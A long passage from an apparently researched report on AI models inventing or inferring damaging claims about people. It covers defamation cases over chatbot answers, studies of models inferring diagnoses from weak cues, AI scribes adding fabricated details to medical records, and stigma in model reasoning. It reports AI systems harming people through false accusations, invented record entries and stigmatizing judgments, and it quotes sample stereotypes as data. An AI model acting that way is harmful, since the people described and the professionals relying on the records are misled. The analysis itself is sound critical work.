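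Blocking a person's name also hides true information about them. An error message hides the false claim that Hood was convicted, but it also hides his role in exposing a bribery scandal, for which a court commended his courage (UTS, 2024). A filter that matches a string of letters affects everyone with that name, and if it covers all output, the chatbot can't summarize a document that contains the name. Microsoft's fixed reply clears Bernklau, but it also introduces the false accusations to people who had never heard them.

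Lind would have to discover the false answer before she could ask for its removal, and she may never see it. OpenAI accepts requests to remove personal data from ChatGPT's answers, but it asks for proof of identity, decides case by case and can't affect other companies' products. If it did block her name, a recruiter comparing candidates would get a summary for each of the others and an error message for her, and some recruiters would hold that against her.

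The Munich publishers got a better result. By the time of the ruling, Google's overview carried a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm mentioned in similar contexts. This removes the false link while keeping the true facts, but someone has to know that there are two parties and which facts belong to each.

### What courts have decided

| Ruling | Decided | Left open |
|---|---|---|
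| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia, 19 May 2025 | OpenAI won without a trial | Liability when a reader believes a false answer |
| LG München I, 28 May 2026 | The AI Overview is Google's own statement, and Google must stop most of the disputed claims | Whether Google must check before anyone complains |
| *Starbuck v. Google*, Delaware, 24 July 2026 | The lawsuit may proceed | Whether Google is liable |
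| LG Aachen, 24 September 2026 | Google must stop three false versions of the answer about the doctor | The outcome of any full proceedings |

Walters lost largely because the journalist who read the output didn't believe it. Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) reports that the journalist admitted this and that OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The court found that a reasonable reader in his position couldn't have taken the false accusation as fact, and that Walters had proved neither negligence nor damage. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* adds that the court refused to make a developer automatically liable for every hallucination. The case would be different if a landlord believed a false answer about Lind and turned her away.

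Google argued before the Munich court that users can check the links and know not to trust AI text blindly. The court replied that the chance to disprove a statement doesn't free its maker from liability. It also saw a gap in liability specific to falsehoods made by joining facts. The publishers couldn't sue the linked websites, because none of those sites had made the false claim, so nobody would be responsible if Google weren't. The ruling is an interim injunction, and Google announced in June 2026 that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

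The Aachen court followed the Munich court's reasoning and extended it from AI Overviews to AI Mode. Google had twice received the doctor's objections and declined to act. According to Pfitzer, the court reasoned that Google could have entered those objections into its own AI, which would have identified the statements as false. As a general test, this seems to rely too much on the model, because a model that accepts any objection would also withdraw true statements. Comparing the answer with its sources, which both courts also mentioned, is a sounder check.

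German courts may not all agree on who is responsible for AI answers. tokenfeed's *Two courts, one AI, zero agreement on who’s responsible* reports that a Berlin court dismissed a perfume company's case in June and treated Google's AI answers as a new format for other people's content. That dispute was about brand names and cheaper imitations, so it is weak evidence of how courts would treat false claims about a person.

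In Delaware, the activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, falsely accused him of sexual assault. Judge Meghan Adams let the case continue under ordinary defamation rules and postponed the new questions about AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026). One of those questions is whether Google deliberately built in a bias against Starbuck, which he says he learned from the chatbot. Adams declined to reject this theory before the parties had exchanged evidence. A chatbot's description of its own programming is weak evidence for the theory, because the model can invent such a description as easily as it can invent a biography.

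Hood never went to court. The Courier's *Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant* reports that he had hoped for a correction and that the case would have cost him tens of thousands of dollars, which he called "a huge factor" in dropping it.

A complaint to a data protection authority is a cheaper route. noyb, which also filed the complaint about the date of birth, filed one for Holmen with the Norwegian authority in March 2025. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine. noyb argues that the GDPR's accuracy rule covers data inside the model as well as what users see, so blocking a false claim wouldn't be enough. These are noyb's arguments, not a regulator's findings. The Munich court couldn't test them because the GDPR protects only natural persons and the claimants there were companies.

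## How weak cues become causes and diagnoses

A model can misdescribe someone even when all its source pages are about the right person. Two facts about a person often leave a gap, and the model fills it with the most plausible connection. For example, Marta Lind thanked a support group in 2021, and a newsletter placed her in another town a year later. The model's answer says that Lind was ill because an illness would explain both facts.

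Models can make small additions of this kind even when they only have to reword a text. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, rewrite 63 notes from a German hospital in language for patients. One psychiatrist had noted that a patient felt she was sleeping and didn't look at the clock. The model wrote that she felt she wasn't sleeping, "as she avoids looking at the clock", which reversed the first observation and presented the second as the reason. Another note mentioned that a patient's family doctor was going on holiday, and the model added that this might affect the patient's care.

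The prompt told the model to include only information that the note explicitly stated, but the psychiatrists counted 134 errors in 20 of the rewritten notes. Of these, 55 were speculation, which appeared in 19 of the 20 notes. These counts are a poor guide to current rates because the raters' agreement was slightly below the usual minimum (0.64 against 0.67) and newer models probably do better. Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues concede that the remark about the holiday may match what the psychiatrist was thinking, which is part of why such additions are hard to spot.

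### Three questions in one sentence

The sentence about Lind's depressive episode, departure and recovery answers three separate questions at once.

| Question | What would help to answer it | What Lind's fragments contain |
|---|---|---|
| Is the attribute present? | Symptoms, a diagnosis or Lind's own account | A thank-you to a support group |
| Did it cause the event? | A reason to think she would otherwise have stayed | Nothing |
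| Do the fragments state it? | A passage that does | Nothing |

A model can be right about a diagnosis but wrong about what it caused. Lind, for example, might have had depression but moved because her partner found a job. A claim can also be true even when the available fragments don't support it.

Hedging often covers only one of a sentence's claims. "Lind may have had depression, which led her to leave teaching" hedges the illness but states as fact that she left teaching and that the illness was the cause.

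### What the support group is worth as evidence

Suppose 10% of people like Lind had a depressive episode, and thanking a support group online is three times as common among those who did. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by three:

$$\frac{P(\text{episode} \mid \text{post})}{P(\text{no episode} \mid \text{post})} = 3 \times \frac{0.10}{0.90} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Odds of one to three are a probability of 25%. Counting people gives the same result. Of 1,000 such people, 100 had an episode and 900 didn't. If 30% of those who had an episode and 10% of those who didn't thanked a support group, that makes 30 people with an episode and 90 without. So 30 of the 120 people who thanked a support group, or 25%, had an episode.

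Now suppose that an episode makes a teacher leave the job with probability 0.4, and that someone who left for this reason moves in order to recover with probability 0.5. Of the 30 people with an episode, 12 left teaching because of it and 6 of those moved to recover. The whole story is true of 6 of the 120:

$$P(\text{story}) = 0.25 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.05$$

These numbers are invented, but even fairly large changes to them would not justify the sentence. The probability of an episode would reach 90% only if the post were 81 times as common among people who had one as among people who had not. Even if Lind had announced the diagnosis herself, the whole story would have a probability of only 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%.

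The move is weak evidence of illness. If people who had an episode are 1.2 times as likely to move as people who did not, the newsletter raises the probability of an episode from 25% to about 29%. The move seems to be much stronger evidence once a story links it to the illness, because the two then appear to confirm each other.

### Why the longer story is more convincing

Adding a detail can't make a claim more probable. For any two statements $A$ and $B$,

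$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

People often judge otherwise, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people chose the second option because it fit the description better, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Similarly, "Marta Lind moved" is more probable than "Marta Lind moved home to recover", but it leaves the reader wondering why she moved.

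Another reason, specific to language models, is that they learn which text is probable, and a sentence can be a likely continuation even if the event it describes is unlikely. Suppose illness is behind only 5% of moves by teachers who once thanked a support group. When illness isn't the cause, people rarely have a reason to mention the group and the move together. Most texts that mention both would then be about illness, and a model trained on them would learn that illness is the usual continuation. The same selection in what people write about led to the spouses and prizes attributed to the Prospect writer's friends.

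The strongest recent models rarely commit the conjunction fallacy when tested on it directly. *OptimismBench* (2026) used 50 items to check whether models rated a combination as more probable than one of its parts. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never did so in English, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%.

Some of this success may come from recognizing a famous puzzle. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave a model called Jev a Linda-type problem and an edited version with the same logic, 500 times each. Jev answered the original correctly every time and the edited version incorrectly every time, regardless of the order of the answers. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) made the puzzle trivial by stating that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asking which is more likely, that she is active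 in the movement or that she is a bank teller. The paper presents the solution from OpenAI's o1 as an example of "reasoning delirium".

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) reports a similar weakness in eight models. The models solved 96% of standard probability exercises but only 59% of counterintuitive ones, and did more than 20% worse when familiar puzzles were disguised. A misleading suggestion in the prompt lowered performance by up to 34%. The question "What illness made Lind give up teaching?" contains such a suggestion.

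In all these tests, the model gives a probability, makes a choice or solves an exercise. Someone who asks a chatbot who Lind is doesn't present "she moved" and "she moved to recover" as alternatives, so the model never has to compare them. A model can therefore get a perfect score on the Linda puzzle and still write the longer story about Lind.

### How often such guesses are right

Models are good at inferring personal attributes from ordinary text. According to *Position* (2025), Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could infer someone's location, occupation or ethnicity from conversations that contained no direct identifiers.

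In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) tested this on conversations similar to Lind's case. They took 240 profiles from a US health survey and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play each person in a chat about their troubles, with instructions to treat personal details as private. GPT-5.4 played the chatbot without seeing the profile. GPT-5.4 then read each finished conversation and tried to infer 21 attributes, with up to three guesses for each.

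It made guesses about nine attributes per conversation on average. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its guesses was right 94.3% of the time. Accuracy varied widely between attributes:

| Attribute | Conversations with a guess | First guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Current or past mental health conditions | 234 | 94.9% |
| Marital status | 107 | 93.5% |
| Level of depression | 206 | 72.8% |
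| Occupation | 108 | 64.8% |
| How often depressed | 152 | 50.7% |
| How often the person gets social or emotional support | 164 | 39.6% |

The 94.9% figure is weaker evidence for letting a model infer a diagnosis than it looks, because the simulated people made the task easier. By design, two-thirds of them had moderate or serious distress. They also revealed more about their health than real clients do. The model found evidence of a mental health condition in 97.5% of the simulated conversations, compared with 57.5% of real counselling transcripts. The scores also mix attributes the person stated with attributes the model had to infer, and they leave out every attribute for which the model made no guess.

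### The case for inference, and its limits

Medicine provides the best case for allowing inference. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient who has burning stomach pain after meals, wakes at night in pain, and has taken ibuprofen daily without food for six months. A doctor may never say "peptic ulcer" aloud, but the note should still include the likely diagnosis.

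In one study, an AI judge checked model-written notes for 100 consultations. When the judge counted every claim not explicitly stated in the consultation as a hallucination, the average rate was 35.2%. When it accepted reasonable clinical inferences, the rate fell to 9.1%, close to the human annotators' 10.4%. The researchers work for a company that sells such software, and similar averages don't prove that the judge and the annotators objected to the same claims. But the distinction between reasonable inference and hallucination is sound, and a rule against all inference would make many useful documents worse.

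Lind's diagnosis wouldn't pass their test of whether a trained clinician would draw the inference from the symptoms, because Lind has no recorded symptoms. The ulcer patient in the example note has several specific symptoms and has taken a drug known to cause the disease, and a doctor can examine the patient and order tests. The note also qualifies the diagnosis with "likely".

Accuracy over a whole dataset doesn't settle whether a claim about one person is justified. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) writes down what someone trying to infer attributes wants to maximize:

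$$\mathbb{E}_{(u,t) \sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_u^{(j)} = y_u^{(j)}\right] \right]$$

Here $t$ is the text by user $u$, $\hat{y}_u^{(j)}$ is the guess about attribute $j$ and $y_u^{(j)}$ is the truth. The formula counts correct guesses and averages them over everyone in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. A correct guess counts the same whether it came from a detailed confession or one ambiguous post. As on most benchmarks, abstaining scores no higher than a wrong guess, which rewards guessing.

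The average also depends on who is in the dataset. Suppose a model flags a condition in 95% of the people who have it and 20% of those who don't. In a group where 80% have the condition, 95% of its flags are correct. In a group where 10% have it, only 35% are correct (95 correct flags and 180 false ones per 1,000 people). A recruiter who looks up Lind is working with a group more like the second.

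A profile also combines many guesses. At the accuracy Wang and colleagues measured, if a model guesses nine attributes from a conversation, about seven will be correct and two false, and the profile doesn't show which.

### Diagnosing too early

A careful clinician with too little information asks for more. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) used 1,048 real psychiatric notes from a Romanian hospital to test whether language models do the same. The researchers divided each note into up to five parts, starting with the symptoms at admission, followed by the patient's history, examinations and other illnesses. Two psychiatrists marked the earliest point at which the note justified a diagnosis, or recorded that it never did. A third settled disagreements about whether the information was sufficient.

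Even when they had the complete note and were allowed to abstain, most of the nine models diagnosed more than 60% of the cases that the psychiatrists considered to have too little information. Gemma 3 27B diagnosed over 90% of them. Mistral 3.1 diagnosed fewer of them, but it also declined to diagnose nearly 60% of the cases with enough information. When the notes arrived part by part and the prompt only asked for a diagnosis, most diagnoses came too early, and these were less accurate than those made on time. At the first stage, GPT-5.4 asked for more information in about a quarter of the cases where it should have, and Claude Opus 4.6 did in more than half.

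Telling the models to wait reduced early diagnoses but also made the models miss many justified ones. Presacan and colleagues can't tell whether the remaining early diagnoses occurred because the models misjudged the evidence or because they didn't follow the prompt. Only 9% of the cases had insufficient evidence, all from one hospital, so the rates for those cases are rough.

The models probably perform better on these hospital records than they would on a case like Lind's. Everyone in the dataset was a psychiatric inpatient, so some diagnosis was nearly always correct and the model only had to identify it. Lind's post contains less information than the first part of an admission note, and most likely no diagnosis applies to her.

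### When a guess enters a record

Many doctors and social workers now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a conversation and draft the notes. A wrong answer in a chat may disappear when the user closes the window, but a wrong statement in a medical or social-care file stays there, usually under the name of a professional who appears to have observed it.

A social worker told the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, that a summary from one of these tools falsely indicated suicidal thoughts. Social Work Today reports that the client hadn't talked about suicide at any point. The institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 local authorities in England and Scotland in 2025, according to the social care advice organisation CASCAIDr (2026). Interviews like these show that the error happens, but not how often. The social workers took full responsibility for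 the tools' output but differed in how reliable they thought it was, according to the excerpt in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*. Some probably check it less carefully than others.

Some hospital clinicians who used an ambient scribe tool in an outpatient trial said it favoured particular diagnoses and their typical features. One complained that it "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, which evaluated the trial, reports that 47% of the staff who answered a survey had noticed hallucinations. These are staff impressions, and nobody counted the affected notes.

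Staff from Ontario's health ministry and its agency Ontario Health tested 20 AI scribes on simulated consultations, and the province's auditor general published the results. Nine scribes fabricated information or treatment suggestions, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). Twelve recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. The findings cover tools in use up to summer 2025, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank. Each figure is the number of scribes that made the error at least once, not the share of notes that contained it.

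In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) counted the notes that contained errors. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors, and two models then tried to refute each one, with a third to break ties. After these checks, 31.3% of the notes still had at least one error.

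Many of the surviving errors were details that usually appear in such a note but had no source in the conversation. Two of the products recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations, including one in which the doctor had said an examination wasn't possible. Other notes added that symptoms disturbed a patient's sleep, which nobody had mentioned, or gave a patient a name and sex that weren't in the recording. One scribe recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain whose answer about allergies was inaudible. That false entry could have led doctors to withhold aspirin.

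In the largest group of diagnosis errors in this audit, 53 findings from a single product, the notes left out working diagnoses that the doctor had stated. Invented diagnoses don't stand out, so the evidence that scribes add psychiatric conclusions still comes mainly from individual reports, and how often they do so is unknown.

The rate of one note in three also depends on how strict the reviewers were. When they had to dismiss any alleged error they could reasonably defend, they confirmed 9.3% of a sample of alleged errors. With a lenient instruction, they confirmed 79.0% of the same sample. Depending on the standard, 28% to 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. Two clinicians upheld 32 of 33 confirmed errors, but they also accepted all 13 rejected errors that Fox and colleagues had mixed in, so their approval is weak evidence for the stricter count.

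Much lower published figures may describe a similar problem measured in different units. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences and judged 44% of those hallucinations significant. At that rate, if errors were independent, a 25-sentence note would have a 31% chance of containing at least one hallucination ($1 - 0.9853^{25}$).

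A false statement in a file can pass the checks that should catch it. If a scribe wrongly records suicidal thoughts in Lind's file and another model later repeats the claim in a summary, a precision check of the summary against the file will count the claim as supported.

### What chat assistants store about their users

Several chatbots also store information about their users. ChatGPT's memory feature saves short statements about a user and supplies them to the model in later conversations. Storing conclusions as well as facts can help systems predict what a user will want next, as *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes.

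*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 of these memories from the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had requested and donated their data. Only 4% followed an explicit request to remember something. About half (52%) described the user's psychology, mostly wishes and goals but also emotions and beliefs. ChatGPT had stored health information about 35% of the participants, although OpenAI's policy is not to save sensitive details unless the user asks.

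GPT-4o then rated how well each user's history supported each memory:

| Rating | Share of memories |
|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

Dash and colleagues conclude that most memories are faithful, and the ratings support this. The bottom two rows still amount to about 185 memories, or nearly three for each of the 65 participants who had any. Some of those may be accurate, because GPT-4o rated them without access to files that users had uploaded. For example, it rated a memory of one user's name as unsupported, although the name could have come from an uploaded file.

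One participant asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." GPT-4o rated this as weakly supported, but it is probably true and does little harm if it isn't. If Lind asked how to help a colleague with depression and ChatGPT stored that she had depression, it would be making a similar inference from what a user asks about to a fact about the user. But the guess would be much worse, because people often ask about other people's illnesses.

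Memories can contain causes too. One entry records that a user relies on ChatGPT's advice because of limited access to doctors and a lack of money. The entry is a fair summary if the user gave those reasons, but it has the same fault as the sentence about Lind if ChatGPT supplied them. The entry alone doesn't show which happened.

Wrong entries may also shape later ones. On average, 70% of the words in a memory appeared in the same conversation or in memories from it. Including the user's earlier history and memories raised the share to 84%. Dash and colleagues suggest that old memories influence new ones, though a longer history would contain more matching words anyway. Users can read, correct and delete what ChatGPT has stored, but someone who never asked it to remember anything may not think to check.

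## How one stigmatized attribute leads the model to others

Once a model has written that Marta Lind had a depressive episode, it can easily go on to claim that she couldn't cope with a class, that she would struggle in another job, and that a family should be wary of her. Each of these claims rests on common beliefs about depression, not on any new information about Lind.

*Conceptualizing Stigma* (Link and Phelan, 2001) describes how this works in society. It defines stigma as several things occurring together: people single out a difference and label it, common beliefs tie the label to undesirable traits, and the labelled people become "them" instead of "us", lose status and face discrimination. The term applies only where somebody has the social, economic or political power to carry all this out.

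They prefer the word "label" to "attribute" because an attribute sounds like something the person really has. Other people attach a label, and it may be wrong, as it was for women labelled witches. Lind's depression is so far only a label in this sense.

By this definition, a chatbot's sentence can contain the label and the stereotype, but there is no stigma until someone, such as a recruiter, turns Lind down because of them. Most studies of language models use "stigma" more loosely, for any answer or phrase that expresses one of the components.

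Link and Phelan also report a 1987 experiment that isolates the effect of a label. Respondents read about a person who was randomly labeled either a former mental patient or a former back-pain patient. Respondents who thought mental patients in general were dangerous tended to reject the former mental patient, but this belief had no bearing on respondents' reactions to the back-pain patient. The mental patient label led respondents to apply a belief they already held to the person described.

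A language model might infer a disorder from a behaviour, infer danger or incapacity from the disorder, and then make a prediction about the person's work, family or involvement in crime. Researchers have mostly tested these steps one at a time.

### Would you work with this person?

Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health*, gave five models a survey that sociologists use to measure stigma among Americans. Each prompt contained a vignette describing a fictional person with symptoms of depression, schizophrenia or alcohol dependence, or with only "daily troubles". In the "daily troubles" vignette, which is the control, the person sometimes worries or sleeps badly but is getting along pretty well.

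Moore and colleagues varied the person's gender, race and education, which gave 72 vignettes, and asked 14 questions about each. Six of the questions made up the stigma score. Five of these asked whether the model would accept the person as a friend, neighbour, colleague, evening companion or relative by marriage, and the sixth asked how likely the person was to be violent towards others.

GPT-4o gave stigmatizing answers 38% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 75% of the time. For a person with alcohol dependence, the rates were 43% and 79%, and every model always declined to have that person marry into the family. Llama 3.1 405B almost always rated the person with symptoms of schizophrenia as likely to be violent. No model gave stigmatizing answers about the control.

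Larger models didn't reliably show less stigma. Within the Llama 3.1 family, the largest model (405 billion parameters) showed less stigma than the smallest (8 billion) but more than the middle one (70 billion). The prompt also helped the models by summarizing guidelines for good therapy, including an instruction not to stigmatize.

A language model has no family or neighbours, so its "willingness" is only a preference for one answer over another. Moore and colleagues caution that survey answers are not the same as behaviour. It is also debatable whether some of the answers show stigma, since plenty of people without much prejudice would hesitate about a marriage to someone who can't currently stop drinking. The violence question is better evidence, because the schizophrenia vignette describes a man who withdraws to his room and hears voices, with no mention of violence. The models date from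 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

### Stigma in the reasoning

Moore and colleagues scored only the option the model chose. Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, also had models write out their reasoning and searched it for stigma. They kept the four existing vignettes and added ones for bipolar disorder, borderline personality disorder, eating disorders and psychosis. None of the vignettes names a diagnosis. Each model answered 336 prompts, one for each combination of eight conditions, three levels of education and 14 questions. The eight models were Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.1, three Llama models and two open models from OpenAI.

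Seven of the questions resembled those in Moore and colleagues' score, with one added about self-harm. The other seven asked whether the person was mentally ill or having normal ups and downs, and whether the cause might be God's will, brain chemistry, genes, upbringing or bad character.

Two clinical psychologists drew up a taxonomy of stigma from earlier research and refined it using examples from the models. The table lists the six categories they found in the reasoning, with an example of each.

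| Category | Example from a model's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Danger | Working closely with a withdrawn man who hears voices would be unsafe |
| Incompetence | A man who drinks and cancels plans with his family would be unreliable at work |
| Treating normal or cultural behaviour as illness | A man on a "clean eating" challenge shows signs of an eating disorder |
| Social undesirability | A man with everyday worries is "a plausible candidate" for friendship |
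| Burden on others | A woman with symptoms of schizophrenia would pose challenges for a family |
| Treatment stigma | A man with symptoms of schizophrenia needs treatment, "not socializing" |

Two further categories, the belief that nobody recovers and the belief that illness is a moral failing, had no examples. Sankar and colleagues can't tell whether these beliefs are absent from the models or the questions failed to elicit them.

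The examples cover every step of the chain. The remark about clean eating goes from behaviour to disorder, the one about voices from symptoms to danger, and the one about cancelled plans from a family complaint to a prediction about work. But they come from separate answers, so they don't show one model going all the way from a weak cue to a crime.

Claude Opus 4.5 then searched all the reasoning for passages that fit the taxonomy and scored each from 1 (no stigma) to 5 (overt stigma). A reasoning trace counted as stigmatizing if at least one passage scored 2 or higher. In every model, far more traces than final answers met this threshold. Raising the threshold to 3 left a gap for most models, but for the Llama models the rate in the reasoning fell to about the rate in the answers.

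Part of this gap comes from the method, because a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, while a trace contains dozens of words and counts as stigmatizing if it includes one mildly stigmatizing phrase. The comparison between models is more informative. The more capable Claude models gave fewer stigmatizing answers than others, but their reasoning showed no such improvement. Reasoning before answering also made the final answers less stigmatizing. Checking only the answers would therefore suggest progress that doesn't appear in the reasoning.

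### When ordinary worry becomes a symptom

The control vignette matters most for someone like Lind because the person in it has no disorder. Moore and colleagues had found no stigma there. Across 42 answers per model, Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning received 18 stigma tags, about 0.4 per answer, while the other models' reasoning received 40 to 58 each, or about 1 to 1.4 per answer. Most of the tags were for treating normal behaviour as illness.

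Opus was also the judge and may have graded its own phrasing more leniently. The questions probably contributed too, since one was how likely the person is to have a mental illness, and a model can hardly answer that without discussing illness.

In the main experiment, the prompt told the model to act as an expert therapist. Without that role, the models treated the control's worries as symptoms less often. The role generally made the final answers less stigmatizing and the reasoning more stigmatizing, though the smaller OpenAI model was a slight exception. Some errors occurred only with the role, such as reading prayer as a possible psychiatric symptom or overemphasizing brain chemistry. Sankar and colleagues think that models take on a therapist's diagnostic work but neglect the rest, including recognizing ordinary ups and downs. Asking a chatbot for a "psychological profile" of Lind might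 have the same effect, but nobody seems to have tested this.

The tags for some other conditions are harder to interpret. Eating disorders and bipolar disorder were among the conditions with the most tags, mainly for treating normal behaviour as illness. But Sankar and colleagues wrote the clean-eating vignette to represent an eating disorder, so a model could get a stigma tag for recognizing the condition they had in mind. The clinicians objected that the model ignored the wellness culture in the vignette, which offered an innocent explanation. "Unsupported inference" describes that error better than "stigma", since it would be a mistake even if eating disorders carried no stigma.

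### Raising a stereotype and then overriding it

Sankar and colleagues count a stereotype against a model even when the model mentions it and then decides against it, which careful people also do. They argue that the models were mostly outweighing stereotypes with other considerations, not rejecting them. For example, one model accepted a depressed woman marrying into the family on the grounds that depression is treatable and stigma is unethical. That reasoning still implies that an untreatable illness would be a good reason to turn her away, and this idea could return in a conversation where nothing outweighs it. They never saw a model call a stereotype unfounded and discard it on clinical grounds. They add that mild cases get low scores, and that their main findings largely hold at the stricter threshold.

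The reply is convincing for the example about marriage but less convincing as a general rule. Suppose a model considers whether Lind's support group suggests depression, concludes that the post has too little evidence, and leaves the subject out of its answer. The reasoning included a stigmatizing idea, but the answer is what Lind would want. Anyone counting such passages needs to separate "this is treatable, so she is acceptable" from "nothing here shows that she is ill".

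Sankar and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning can differ from what determined its answer. Their prompt asked for a scratchpad, then the answer, then a short rationale, so the rationale justifies a choice the model had already made. DeepSeek and the OpenAI models produced additional internal reasoning, which the software removed before anyone could examine it.

The judge did well when two clinicians checked its tags on 100 examples. They accepted 98 of its 103 tags and found nine it had missed. But they could see the judge's tags as they reviewed, which tends to produce more agreement than tagging from scratch. They also accepted any score within one point of their own, and the two thresholds, 2 and 3, are only one point apart.

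BetterHelp, an online therapy company, employed the researchers and funded the work. It sells sessions with human therapists, so it could benefit from evidence that chatbots reason badly about patients. The company has published the data and code, so others can repeat the analysis. A bigger limitation is that the models produced all their reasoning in response to multiple-choice questions, while a user who looks up Lind gets free text.

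### Associations in models that pass bias tests

A model can also avoid stigmatizing answers to direct questions and still associate groups with stereotypes. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) first confirmed that GPT-4 did well on standard bias tests. When a question about two people couldn't be answered from the text, it chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. They then gave eight models a task adapted from a psychological test of automatic associations. The prompt names two groups and lists words in random order. Half of the words fit a stereotype of one group, and the model must write one of the two group names next to each word.

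If $p_1$ is the share of negative words that the model gives to the stigmatized group, and $p_2$ the share of positive words that it gives to the other group, the score is

$$\text{bias} = p_1 + p_2 - 1$$

A model that assigns six of eight negative words and five of eight positive words in line with the stereotype scores 0.75 + 0.625 − 1, or 0.375. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the model assigned every word in line with the stereotype.

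The models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. Among the health topics, disability and age produced stronger associations than mental illness. Some of the strongest associations linked the word "black" with guilt and weapons. Bai and colleagues also had the models choose between two fictional people for a task or a role. The models again tended to disadvantage people with a disability or a mental illness, but less consistently than in the word task. One reason may be that the word task forces a choice. A model with only a slight preference for one pairing can pick it every time and get a high score.

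In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the task with newer models on 15 of the stereotypes, including disability and mental illness. They compared the models' answers with and without reasoning.

| Models | Mean bias without reasoning | Mean bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
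| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The first row compares two different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole drop, but Claude was the same model in both conditions. Reasoning had no clear effect on associations without social content, such as the link between the word "cause" and bad things. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in values the models learned in later training, but they allow that the models may only be scoring better on this task. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its word associations when asked to reconsider them, which gives some support to the idea that models can recognize the problem when prompted.

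These results fit what Sankar and colleagues found. If a stereotype comes up during reasoning and the model then overrides it, the reasoning will contain more stigma than the answer. The override seems to work best for stereotypes that are easy to recognize. In the word task, reasoning reduced the association between race and guilt the most, and hardly changed the associations for skin tone and weight. "She had depression, so she left teaching" sounds sympathetic and doesn't resemble a slur, so a model might well leave it in the answer.

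### From one condition to the next in generated text

In *Navigating the Rabbit Hole*, Magu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) analysed 190,599 longer, freer outputs from Mistral 7B, a small open model. The outputs came from an earlier project that shared two of the researchers. That team gave the model a sentence about a nationality, religion or ethnic group, told it to make the text more toxic, and repeated the instruction on each result. No starting sentence mentioned mental health, but people with mental disorders appeared among the targets.

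Magu and colleagues drew a network with a link from one group to another whenever the second appeared directly after the first in the output. Mental-health groups had on average more than twice as many links as other groups, and could be reached in fewer steps. They were also close to each other, with 76% of the 195 mental-health groups in just two clusters, so an output that attacked people with one condition was often next to outputs that attacked people with another.

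Many of the roughly 24,000 other groups in the network were probably rare, and groups that the model mentions only once or twice have few links. This may explain some of the difference in links. The clustering is better evidence that one stigmatized group leads to others, although a list of disorders in an encyclopedia would produce similar clusters without any hostility.

The study also used Link and Phelan's components of stigma to compare the start of each chain with the first output that named a mental-health group. In the later output, the share of targeted groups described in terms of status loss and discrimination was 70 percentage points higher, and the share labelled was 47 points higher. Since the instructions demanded more toxicity at every step, some increase would be likely whichever group came up. A fairer comparison would use other groups that first appear equally late in a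 chain. Few people who look up Lind will ask for abuse. The study shows which associations the model can produce under pressure, but it does not measure how often they appear in normal use.

### Homelessness, poverty and addiction

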